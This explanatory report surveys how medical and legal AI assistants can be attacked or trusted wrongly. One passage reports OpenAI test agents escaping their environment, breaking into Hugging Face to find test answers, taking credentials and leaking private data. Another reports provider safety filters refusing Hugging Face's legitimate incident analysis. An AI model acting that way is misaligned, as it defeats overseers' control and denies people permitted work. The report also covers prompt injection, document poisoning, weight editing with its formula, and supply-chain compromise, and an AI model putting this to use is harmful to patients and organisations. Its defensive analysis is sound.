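*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) is the source of many reports that commercial chatbots will recommend dangerous drugs. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for treatment. They ran each scenario three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, both with and without a prompt injection, for 216 conversations in total. Some injections used details of the patient's case to steer the model towards a product. Others supplied invented research or guidelines favouring a dangerous drug.

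The model made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the model still made that recommendation in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

These were small, inexpensive models, so the researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the most dangerous scenario, in which the model is manipulated into recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini and four of five on Claude. Without the injection, no model recommended the drug. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that the weakness was not limited to inexpensive ones in October 2025.

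The paper's widely quoted success rate for "extremely high-harm" scenarios, 33 of 36, probably comes from a labelling error. The paper lists five such scenarios, or 45 conversations, and the refusals it describes are consistent with 42 successes. The corrected rate would be 93.3% instead of 91.7%, which does not change the conclusion.

These results apply to a hospital only to a limited extent because of how the text reached the model. The researchers inserted it into the patient's own message, and in the GPT-5 test they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. To do the same, an attacker would need to compromise the patient's device or the software between the patient and the model. The researchers also tested general-purpose models, without the extra checks that a medical product might include.

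Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, gave 13 open models clinical questions along with material such as a fake guideline update containing hidden instructions, and another model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Depending on the model, between 53% and 92% of answers were at least moderately harmful (grade 2 or above), but the share that were severely harmful (grade 3 or 4) ranged from 1.6% to 64%. An attack's overall success rate can therefore hide large differences in the severity of harm. The percentages are likely too high, because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe whenever the grading model failed to return a usable score, which happened in about 27% of gradings across all the attacks they tested.

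### Protecting the document store

The simplest defence is to restrict what the assistant can retrieve. To mislead an assistant that retrieves only from LiverTox, an outsider must alter the original or the hospital's copy, whereas anyone who can publish a web page can try to mislead an assistant that searches the open web. The open web also contains harmful health advice written without language models in mind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) used existing hand-labelled collections of such advice alongside machine-written falsehoods. Restricting retrieval reduces coverage, and it doesn't help with imported letters and clinical notes, which a hospital assistant has to read.

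Version control means keeping every earlier copy of a document and recording who changed what. It suits the changes that the models in Omar and colleagues' test handled worst. A deleted warning is hard to notice in a finished text, but a program that compares two versions line by line will always show the deletion. A pharmacist could then approve or reject the change before the assistant uses it. This works only if the earlier copy was sound and the pharmacist reads the comparison carefully. None of these experiments tested this safeguard.

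Another approach is to retrieve several documents and check whether they agree. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that classifies network traffic as normal or as an attack. Hidden instructions changed the classification in 35% to 55% of cases when the model was given one document, but in only 0.6% to 2.4% when it was given several. The system was a weak classifier even without hidden instructions, and traffic records are very different from medical guidelines, so these rates may not apply to medicine.

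Relying on agreement among the retrieved passages also fails if the attacker plants most of them, as in *PoisonedRAG*. A genuine medical safety update may at first be the only document that contradicts the old advice, and a system that goes with the majority would reject it.

Filters that look for unusual text or images have done poorly. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted passages by their perplexity, but a language model had written most of the text, so it was as fluent as the genuine passages. Any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Removing duplicates made no difference, because the planted passages were all worded differently. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried filters for odd images, odd reports and images that did not match their reports, but the retriever still selected the poisoned entries about as often as before.

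Even a much better filter would produce mostly false alarms, because planted passages are so rare. Suppose a store the size of Rao and colleagues' contains five planted passages, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean passages. It would flag four or five planted passages and about 88 clean ones. A pharmacist could review those in a day or two. With the 2.7 million passages in *PoisonedRAG*, the same filter would raise nearly 27,000 false alarms, more than a hospital could check. Restricting the store therefore makes filtering more practical and attacks harder.

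Apurba and colleagues' filter moves suspicious records down the ranking instead of deleting them, so a false alarm does less harm. The filter restored the system's normal performance when 1% of the records were poisoned, but recovered only 57% of that performance when 30% were poisoned.

Telling the model to be more sceptical causes problems when the retrieved passages are genuine. Zhang, Zeng and Xin found that Astute RAG, which weighs retrieved passages against the model's own knowledge, did well on poisoned passages but scored only 54.8% on a set of research questions with genuine, useful passages. Their alternative generates several answers, some using the passage and some not, and keeps the model's unaided answer unless another looks reliably better or a second model judges the passage reliable. It averaged 78.9% across seven tests, with a lowest score of 69.2%. The best competing method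 averaged 78.0%, but its lowest score was 54.6%.

Removing suspected instructions from documents before the model reads them has also given mixed results. In *MPIB*, this reduced severe harm from 26.6% to 15.6% for one medical model, MedGemma 27B, but increased it from 64.1% to 75.0% for another, MMed-Llama. A combined defence that also cleaned the user's question reduced severe harm from 53.1% to 37.5% for Meditron 70B, but raised its refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. Physicians may well stop using an assistant that refuses harmless questions that often.

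### Why a citation can mislead

Many medical AI assistants link each claim to a source so that the physician can check it. This helps when the model has invented a reference or misread a real one, but not when the source itself is false. If a hospital's guideline gives the wrong dose, the physician who clicks the link will see the same dose as in the answer. The answer passes the check because the physician has only compared it with the text that misled the model.

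Software that tests whether an answer is faithful to its sources does not detect falsified sources either. The more accurately the model repeats a falsified guideline, the higher it scores. A physician under time pressure may also trust a cited answer more than an uncited one, in which case the citation makes the attack more effective.

Models can make a similar mistake. In Omar and colleagues' test, some models that chose a falsified excerpt praised its invented citations as additional evidence.

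To catch the error, the physician needs a copy the attacker could not have changed, such as the guideline on the publisher's own site, or a source that did not take its figures from the same document. The link in the answer may lead back to the hospital's altered copy.

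## How can model files and software be compromised on the way to the user?

A hospital that protects its guidelines still has to trust the model's files and the software that connects its staff to the model. An attacker who tampers with either may be able to steal passwords and patient records or change the model's answers.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

Weights are only numbers, but some file formats can also carry instructions. Pickle, a long-standing format for saving data in the programming language Python, stores the steps for rebuilding the saved data. Python carries out those steps when it loads the file, including any that an attacker has added. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this by storing only numbers and their labels. However, people who share a model often include Python scripts with it, and anyone who runs those scripts is trusting their author, whatever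 format the weights are in.

The attacker gains control of the computer that loads the file, with the same rights as the user's account. On a hospital machine, those rights might include access to patient records, stored passwords and the assistant's guideline database. The model can keep answering normally.

CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that delivered a program for stealing information. According to the headline, 244,000 users received it. If that number comes from a download counter, it overstates the number of victims, because such counters include automated downloads and people who never ran the file. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it.

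Antivirus programs and repository scanners are designed to find hostile code, so they are better suited to detecting this kind of tampering than to detecting edited weights. The fake repository still avoided detection because it contained only a loading script, which fetched the harmful program from another site when it ran. A hospital can block this trick by first loading unfamiliar models on an isolated machine without internet access.

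### Weights edited to give false answers

An attacker can edit a model to give false answers on chosen subjects without adding any hostile code. The edited model still loads and runs normally. Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

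Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used the same kind of edit to plant false medical facts. The method relies on the fact that some tables of weights inside a model work partly like a memory. When the text mentions insulin, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers, k. Multiplying k by the table W gives another list, which steers the model towards what it has learned about insulin. The attacker works out a different list, v*, that would steer it towards a false statement, then changes the table. In simplified form:

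W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v*. For any list of numbers at right angles to k, the added part comes to zero, so the result doesn't change. This is why an edit about insulin can leave unrelated facts almost untouched.

The paper reports changing 1.1% of the model's weights. That matches the size of a single table in GPT-J, which holds 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 67 million of the model's 6 billion.

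The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. On average, the edits made the correct completion less probable and the false one much more probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. In one example, the model repeatedly described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edited model's perplexity on general text did not change. These averages appear to come from one edit at a time, so they don't show that a single model could hold all 1,025 false facts and otherwise stay the same.

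The effect on exam questions was smaller. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), each linked to a question from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model's answer differed from the original model's 36.0% of the time. Some of these changed answers may not have been the ones the attacker wanted, so the attack's success rate may have been lower.

The attacker has to get people to use the altered file but, unlike someone who poisons training data, does not have to get past a developer's filters or wait for a new model. Sharing between research groups could help the attacker, because Han and colleagues expect the false facts to remain after someone fine-tunes the altered model.

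Antivirus software doesn't detect the edit because the model is still a valid file full of numbers. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would reveal any edit, but the hospital has to know which original to use. Someone who downloaded PoisonGPT and checked it against the hash on the same page would have found a match. A publisher's digital signature can help identify the original, and researchers are also trying to detect tampering from the weights.

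### How attackers got into LiteLLM

Many applications reach a model through code that somebody else wrote. LiteLLM is a widely used package that lets an application call hundreds of models in the same way. An organisation can also run it as a gateway, a server that passes all the organisation's questions to the models and returns the answers. An attacker who controlled a gateway could read patients' details or alter a dose without changing the model. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 stole credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems.

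The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. Akamai (2026) reports that on 19 March a group called TeamPCP used a stolen access token to put malicious code into Trivy. This apparently exposed the credentials of every organisation whose automated build process ran the altered scanner, as LiteLLM's did.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that made the theft possible. The build process did not fix which version of Trivy it used, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept long-lived credentials for publishing new releases in that environment. They present this as their current understanding and brought in Mandiant, Google's security investigators, to confirm it.

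On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. Both looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version ran every time Python started, even if the user never used LiteLLM, and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster.

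FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware in LiteLLM was discovered because a mistake in its code made it launch copies of itself until it crashed one of FutureSearch's machines. Without that mistake, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nobody had deliberately installed LiteLLM on the machine; it was brought in by a code editor plug-in that depended on it. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the problem, and LiteLLM's own account closed it, which led FutureSearch to suspect that the attackers controlled that account too.

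The accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, gives times almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than LiteLLM's 40 minutes.

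PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. FutureSearch counted 47,000, but only over 46 minutes. Neither number shows how many victims there were, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

Exposure depended mostly on whether an organisation had pinned LiteLLM, which means specifying the exact version to install. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version automatically. FutureSearch checked 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the altered versions. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected. Its official ready-made server image was also safe because its dependencies were pinned.

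Datadog Security Labs points out that these were the real packages, not imitations, so users could not have detected the attack by checking the package's name. Comparing the packages with LiteLLM's public source code would have helped, because the altered version 1.82.8 had no matching release there. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any package version less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked both altered versions. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets those through.

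The published accounts describe stolen credentials but no altered answers. Credential theft is still serious for a hospital, because an attacker with a stolen database password could rewrite the guidelines that the hospital's assistant retrieves.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion reached

A break-in at Hugging Face could affect far more organisations than one fake repository could, because so many people download models from the site. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The agents had inferred that the site might hold the solutions.

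According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code by exploiting weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. OpenAI says in its technical report that its agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process this data and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

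The agents modified one private repository of Hugging Face's own code, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automated build, but nobody merged or released the change. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still reached one secret object containing 136 keys.

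Neither company reports that the agents altered a hosted model. On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It had also checked its published packages and server images and found them clean. This is good evidence that the agents did not change the models people download, although the search could have missed tampering that did not appear in the records it covered.

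The agents did write to other parts of the site. According to OpenAI's report, they found 14 users' credentials, confirmed that the accounts could make changes, and later put stolen private data in public dataset repositories. They were looking for test solutions, so they had little reason to edit anyone's model weights. An attacker with the same credentials and a different aim could probably have replaced those users' models.

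The agents also replaced a packaged program in a local store inside OpenAI's own research network. Their version used the name of a program that OpenAI's systems trusted. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run the replacement.

### Two files that look harmless alone

A buyer who checks the weights and the installed packages can still miss changes in the small files around them. One such file is the wrapper, a script that prepares the user's question for the model and formats the answer. It reads settings, such as how to display a list, from a separate configuration file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack that splits its hidden condition between these two files. When both parts of the condition are met, the wrapper changes the answer after the model has written it.

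The researchers compared four set-ups: clean files, a trigger only in the settings, a trigger only in the wrapper, and a trigger split between the two. All three triggers worked. The single-file triggers were easy to find, but examining either file alone did not reveal the split one. In a hospital, the settings file might contain an ordinary-looking number and the wrapper an ordinary-looking rounding rule. Only someone who traced how the rule used the number would see that together they changed the dose.

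The tests covered 15 models, including commercial ones accessed over the internet. The planted changes were harmless, such as a banner or an extra disclaimer. On the five models in the main comparison, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of tests without any defence and in 68% to 82% with one of four defences in place. Scores on most of the underlying tasks barely changed, since the model was still doing the same work.

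The figures for the defences are hard to interpret. One defence verified digital signatures on the model and packages but not on the wrapper or settings. It should have had no effect on the attack, yet the success rate for one Llama model fell from 98% to 75%. The success rate may therefore partly reflect differences in how the software displayed or processed the answers. More usefully, the design implies that signing every file, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack, because any change to either breaks its signature. This assumes that the files were clean when signed.

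The attack also needs a secret key that is in neither file, and someone must supply it on the machine where the software runs. A dishonest vendor or contractor who installs the product could do that, but an outsider who can only publish files normally could not. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a hospital that lets a supplier set up the whole system.

### Calling a service or running downloaded weights

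A hospital's exposure depends on whether it sends questions to a provider's model or runs a downloaded one.

| Compromise | Hospital that calls a provider's service | Hospital that runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code | The hospital never loads the file, so the direct danger is to the provider | The hospital's own computers are at risk as soon as staff load it |
| Edited weights | The attacker must change the provider's copy, which could affect every customer; the hospital has no file to check | One careless download is enough, but staff can compare the file with a trusted original |
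| Altered library or gateway | The attacker could steal the hospital's access keys or read and change its traffic | The same, if the hospital uses that software; the attacker may also reach the weights |
| Altered wrapper and settings | The danger remains, because these files can run on the hospital's side | The danger remains, even if the weights are sound |

Running a model locally therefore gives a hospital more control, but its staff have to check every file themselves. A hospital that uses a hosted service leaves most of that work to a provider with more security staff, and has to trust the result. Neither choice protects the hospital from a compromised library such as LiteLLM.

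### When many organisations depend on the same supplier

Dependence on a few suppliers is a risk even if nobody tampers with anything. *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine update to LiteLLM later stopped FutureSearch, the company that discovered the malware in that package, from charging customers for six and a half days in June. The company had alerts for unusually high spending but none for spending that fell to zero, and an engineer noticed by chance. A hospital could miss a similar fault if an update silently turned off its drug-interaction warnings, because staff who saw fewer alerts might assume there was nothing to report.

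A supplier's policies can also block legitimate requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it. A similar filter could plausibly block an emergency doctor's question about a deliberate poisoning.

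When many organizations share a supplier, one failure can affect all of them, even if sharing doesn't make failures more common. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious supplier failure in a given year. On average, one hospital a year is affected, whether they all use different suppliers or all share one. If they use different suppliers that fail independently, the chance that ten or more hospitals are affected in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all share a supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once, and none is left to take the others' patients or notice that its assistant gives different answers from theirs.

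Large suppliers also have advantages. They can afford better security, and one repair protects all their users. For example, PyPI's quarantine stopped new installations of the altered LiteLLM versions worldwide. A hospital with several small suppliers would have more contracts to manage and more software to check.

Using several models also does not guarantee independence. FutureSearch adopted LiteLLM to use models from many providers, so its access to all of them depended on LiteLLM. A hospital that buys a second assistant as a backup would have the same problem if both products shared a gateway, cloud host or underlying model.

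## Do people check the answers, and what happens when they do not?

The damage from an attack depends on whether a physician, lawyer or official notices an error, such as a wrong dose, before acting on it. Most of the evidence on how often people notice comes from models' own mistakes or from errors that researchers inserted for a test.

### Following bad advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines errors of commission as following incorrect advice, and errors of omission as missing problems that the machine did not flag. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) gives medical examples of both. A doctor makes an error of commission by starting HIV drugs dangerously early in a patient with a fungal brain infection because a model recommended it. Never asking about allergies because the model didn't mention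 them is an error of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since there is nothing on the screen to question.

People made both kinds of error before language models existed. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment, including blood thinners. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

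Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment used no real AI, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

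People may be too ready to follow advice of any kind. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes another experiment, in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more believable, which may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

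### What happened when physicians got wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, other sources, or both. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

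Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the group given flawed advice contained no error. If performance on those cases was unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. However, every physician was offered advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

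Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared physicians' answers with and without advice from CORA, an assistant that retrieves medical texts and uses Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage it cited supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

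Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The study's counts also make it possible to calculate the results separately for CORA's right and wrong answers:

| CORA's answer | Number of decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

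When CORA was wrong, the physicians would have done better without it. They had also found those questions harder to begin with, so CORA tended to fail where they were least able to correct it. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer.

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. A hospital looking only at average accuracy might reasonably encourage its staff to trust the assistant more, but that would also make them more likely to accept a poisoned answer. Average accuracy would also be a poor warning of an attack, because if physicians gained and lost at the rates in the table, CORA would improve their overall results until it was wrong about 47% of the time.

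The citations had a large effect on whether physicians kept a correct answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These passages were genuine, unlike a falsified guideline, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer.

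These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

### When advice helped, and how often it misled

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that measured the effect of offering physicians a model's help. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians in that trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care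 but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion.

The benefit of AI advice depends heavily on whether the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a tenfold rise in probability would mean that fewer than one in ten decisions made without AI were accurate.

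Some reported rates of automation bias are low partly because they are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI's advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. Calculated in the same way, the rate in Chanda and colleagues' study would be only 2.3% (17 of 736), but physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where wrong advice contradicted it. The second rate is the relevant one when an attacker controls the advice.

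Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial comparing physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could not distinguish the two sets by computer analysis, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, this analysis would probably not detect a physician who accepted an occasional wrong suggestion.

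The participants in all these trials were professionals. Patients who ask a chatbot about their own treatment usually have less knowledge for checking the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that even among clinicians, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

### Invented cases in court

Courts publish many of their decisions, which provide evidence from real legal work. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing cases that a language model made up. These are ordinary model errors, not the results of attacks, and anyone can catch most of them by looking up the case.

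Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about legal filings containing AI hallucinations. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, so an accusation from the other side is not enough (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). A separate British list also includes suspected cases, so the two totals are not comparable (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

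Many entries in the database end with a warning, so the number of entries is not the number of sanctions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

One of the sanctioned filings came from a Utah case, *Garner v. Kadince*. An unlicensed law clerk at a firm queried ChatGPT, and the answer included a case called *Royer v. Nelson*. The firm's lawyers filed a petition citing that case without reviewing the petition's contents. The opposing lawyers showed that *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output. In May 2025, the Utah Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers who had filed the petition to pay the other side's legal fees, refund their client's fees for the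 petition and give $1,000 to a legal charity. The court took into account that they had admitted the mistake quickly.

The clerk and the lawyers each had a chance to catch the error, but only an opponent with a strong interest in finding mistakes caught it. Most medical, banking and government decisions have no opponent who reads every source, though a hospital pharmacist does check other people's work.

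Charlotin can count only the errors that somebody catches. He told Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, that his total was almost certainly too low. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the database. Charlotin now thinks the number of cases is fairly small, all things considered.

The number of cases also seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. An analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* supports this. It found that the newest models almost never invent academic sources, but it has not been peer reviewed.

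However, part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording cases. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the November total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin apparently added more than 200 of these during 2026. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

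### How missing checks compound an attack

The same gaps in checking determine how much harm a deliberate attack causes. Suppose an attacker has made an assistant give harmful answers to some questions on one topic. The number of harmful actions is then roughly:

harmful actions = N × h × (1 − c × d)

Here N is the number of questions on the topic, h is the share of answers that are harmful, c is the share of answers people check, and d is the share of errors a check catches. The product cd is the share of harmful answers that people stop.

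The numbers in the table are illustrative. They assume 10,000 questions and harmful answers to 6% of them, which is similar to the rate reported for the poisoned vaccine model. Without any checks, there would be 600 harmful actions.

| Answers checked | Errors that a check catches | Harmful actions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 492 |
| 95% | 90% | 87 |
| 95%, but the checker relies on the same poisoned source | 30% | 429 |

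With a good check, increasing the share of answers checked from 20% to 95% prevents 405 harmful actions. With the poor check, 429 harmful actions remain at 95%, and checking every answer would still leave 420. A hospital that records how often its staff check answers, but not how many errors they catch, could believe it was almost safe with either check.

A catch rate of 30% is plausible. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians thought about every question before seeing CORA's answer and then examined its sources, but they still reached the right answer in only 34% of the decisions where CORA was wrong. The researchers had told them not to consult anything else, so physicians who can look up a sound guideline might do better.

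A New York trademark case shows how using AI to check AI output can fail. A lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. He then submitted two more documents with false citations, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

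Schwartz and colleagues saw the same problem in medicine in 2023. GPT-3.5 gave them a treatment plan with two dangerous errors, and GPT-4 reviewed the plan and called it comprehensive and consistent with guidelines. Both models are now obsolete, but the analysis reported by UA.News found that current models prefer their own text to other writers' text more strongly than older models did. Using different models can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, accuracy cues that drew partly on three different model families raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points.

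The formula can also overstate the harm, because it assumes that people act on every harmful answer they don't catch. Some physicians will ignore the assistant. Others will check the answers that look odd, so they are more likely to check a clumsy error than the average answer.

### Errors chosen to escape notice

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but an attacker can lower it by choosing errors that are hard to notice. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that an invented court case is among the easiest errors to catch with verification tools. An attacker who wanted to mislead lawyers would therefore do better to misstate what a real case decided. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were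 false quotations. The analysis includes only errors that somebody found, so the types that are harder to catch may be more common than these percentages suggest.

In medicine, the 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study suggest that pairing a wrong answer with a relevant-looking source would help an attacker. The attacker could also choose a subject that takes a long time to verify, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. A fault aimed at emergency physicians would often reach people working outside their own specialty.

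This strategy has a limit, because the errors that are hardest to notice may do less harm. A pharmacist is likely to question ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, while a dose 20% too high could easily pass but would injure fewer patients. An omitted warning may suit an attacker better, since it can be both dangerous and hard to notice. The Pakistan trial shows that trained physicians miss some deliberate errors, but it did not compare obvious errors with subtle ones.

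### The same mistake in many institutions

Many institutions can use the same model, so the number of questions in the formula may be far larger than one hospital's. If 50 hospitals each matched the first row of the table, there would be 24,600 harmful actions instead of 492.

A shared model also weakens second opinions. Suppose two hospitals' assistants each give harmful answers to 6% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.36% of questions. If they share a poisoned model and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on the full 6%. A patient who asked one of those questions at both hospitals would get the same bad advice twice and might take the agreement as confirmation.

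The evidence for this in practice is indirect. OpenEvidence's large user base shows that many clinicians can depend on one service, but not that they all get the same errors. Vaquill found that 117 of the legal database's American entries involving lawyers named an AI tool, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. This may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity, and most entries do not identify the tool.

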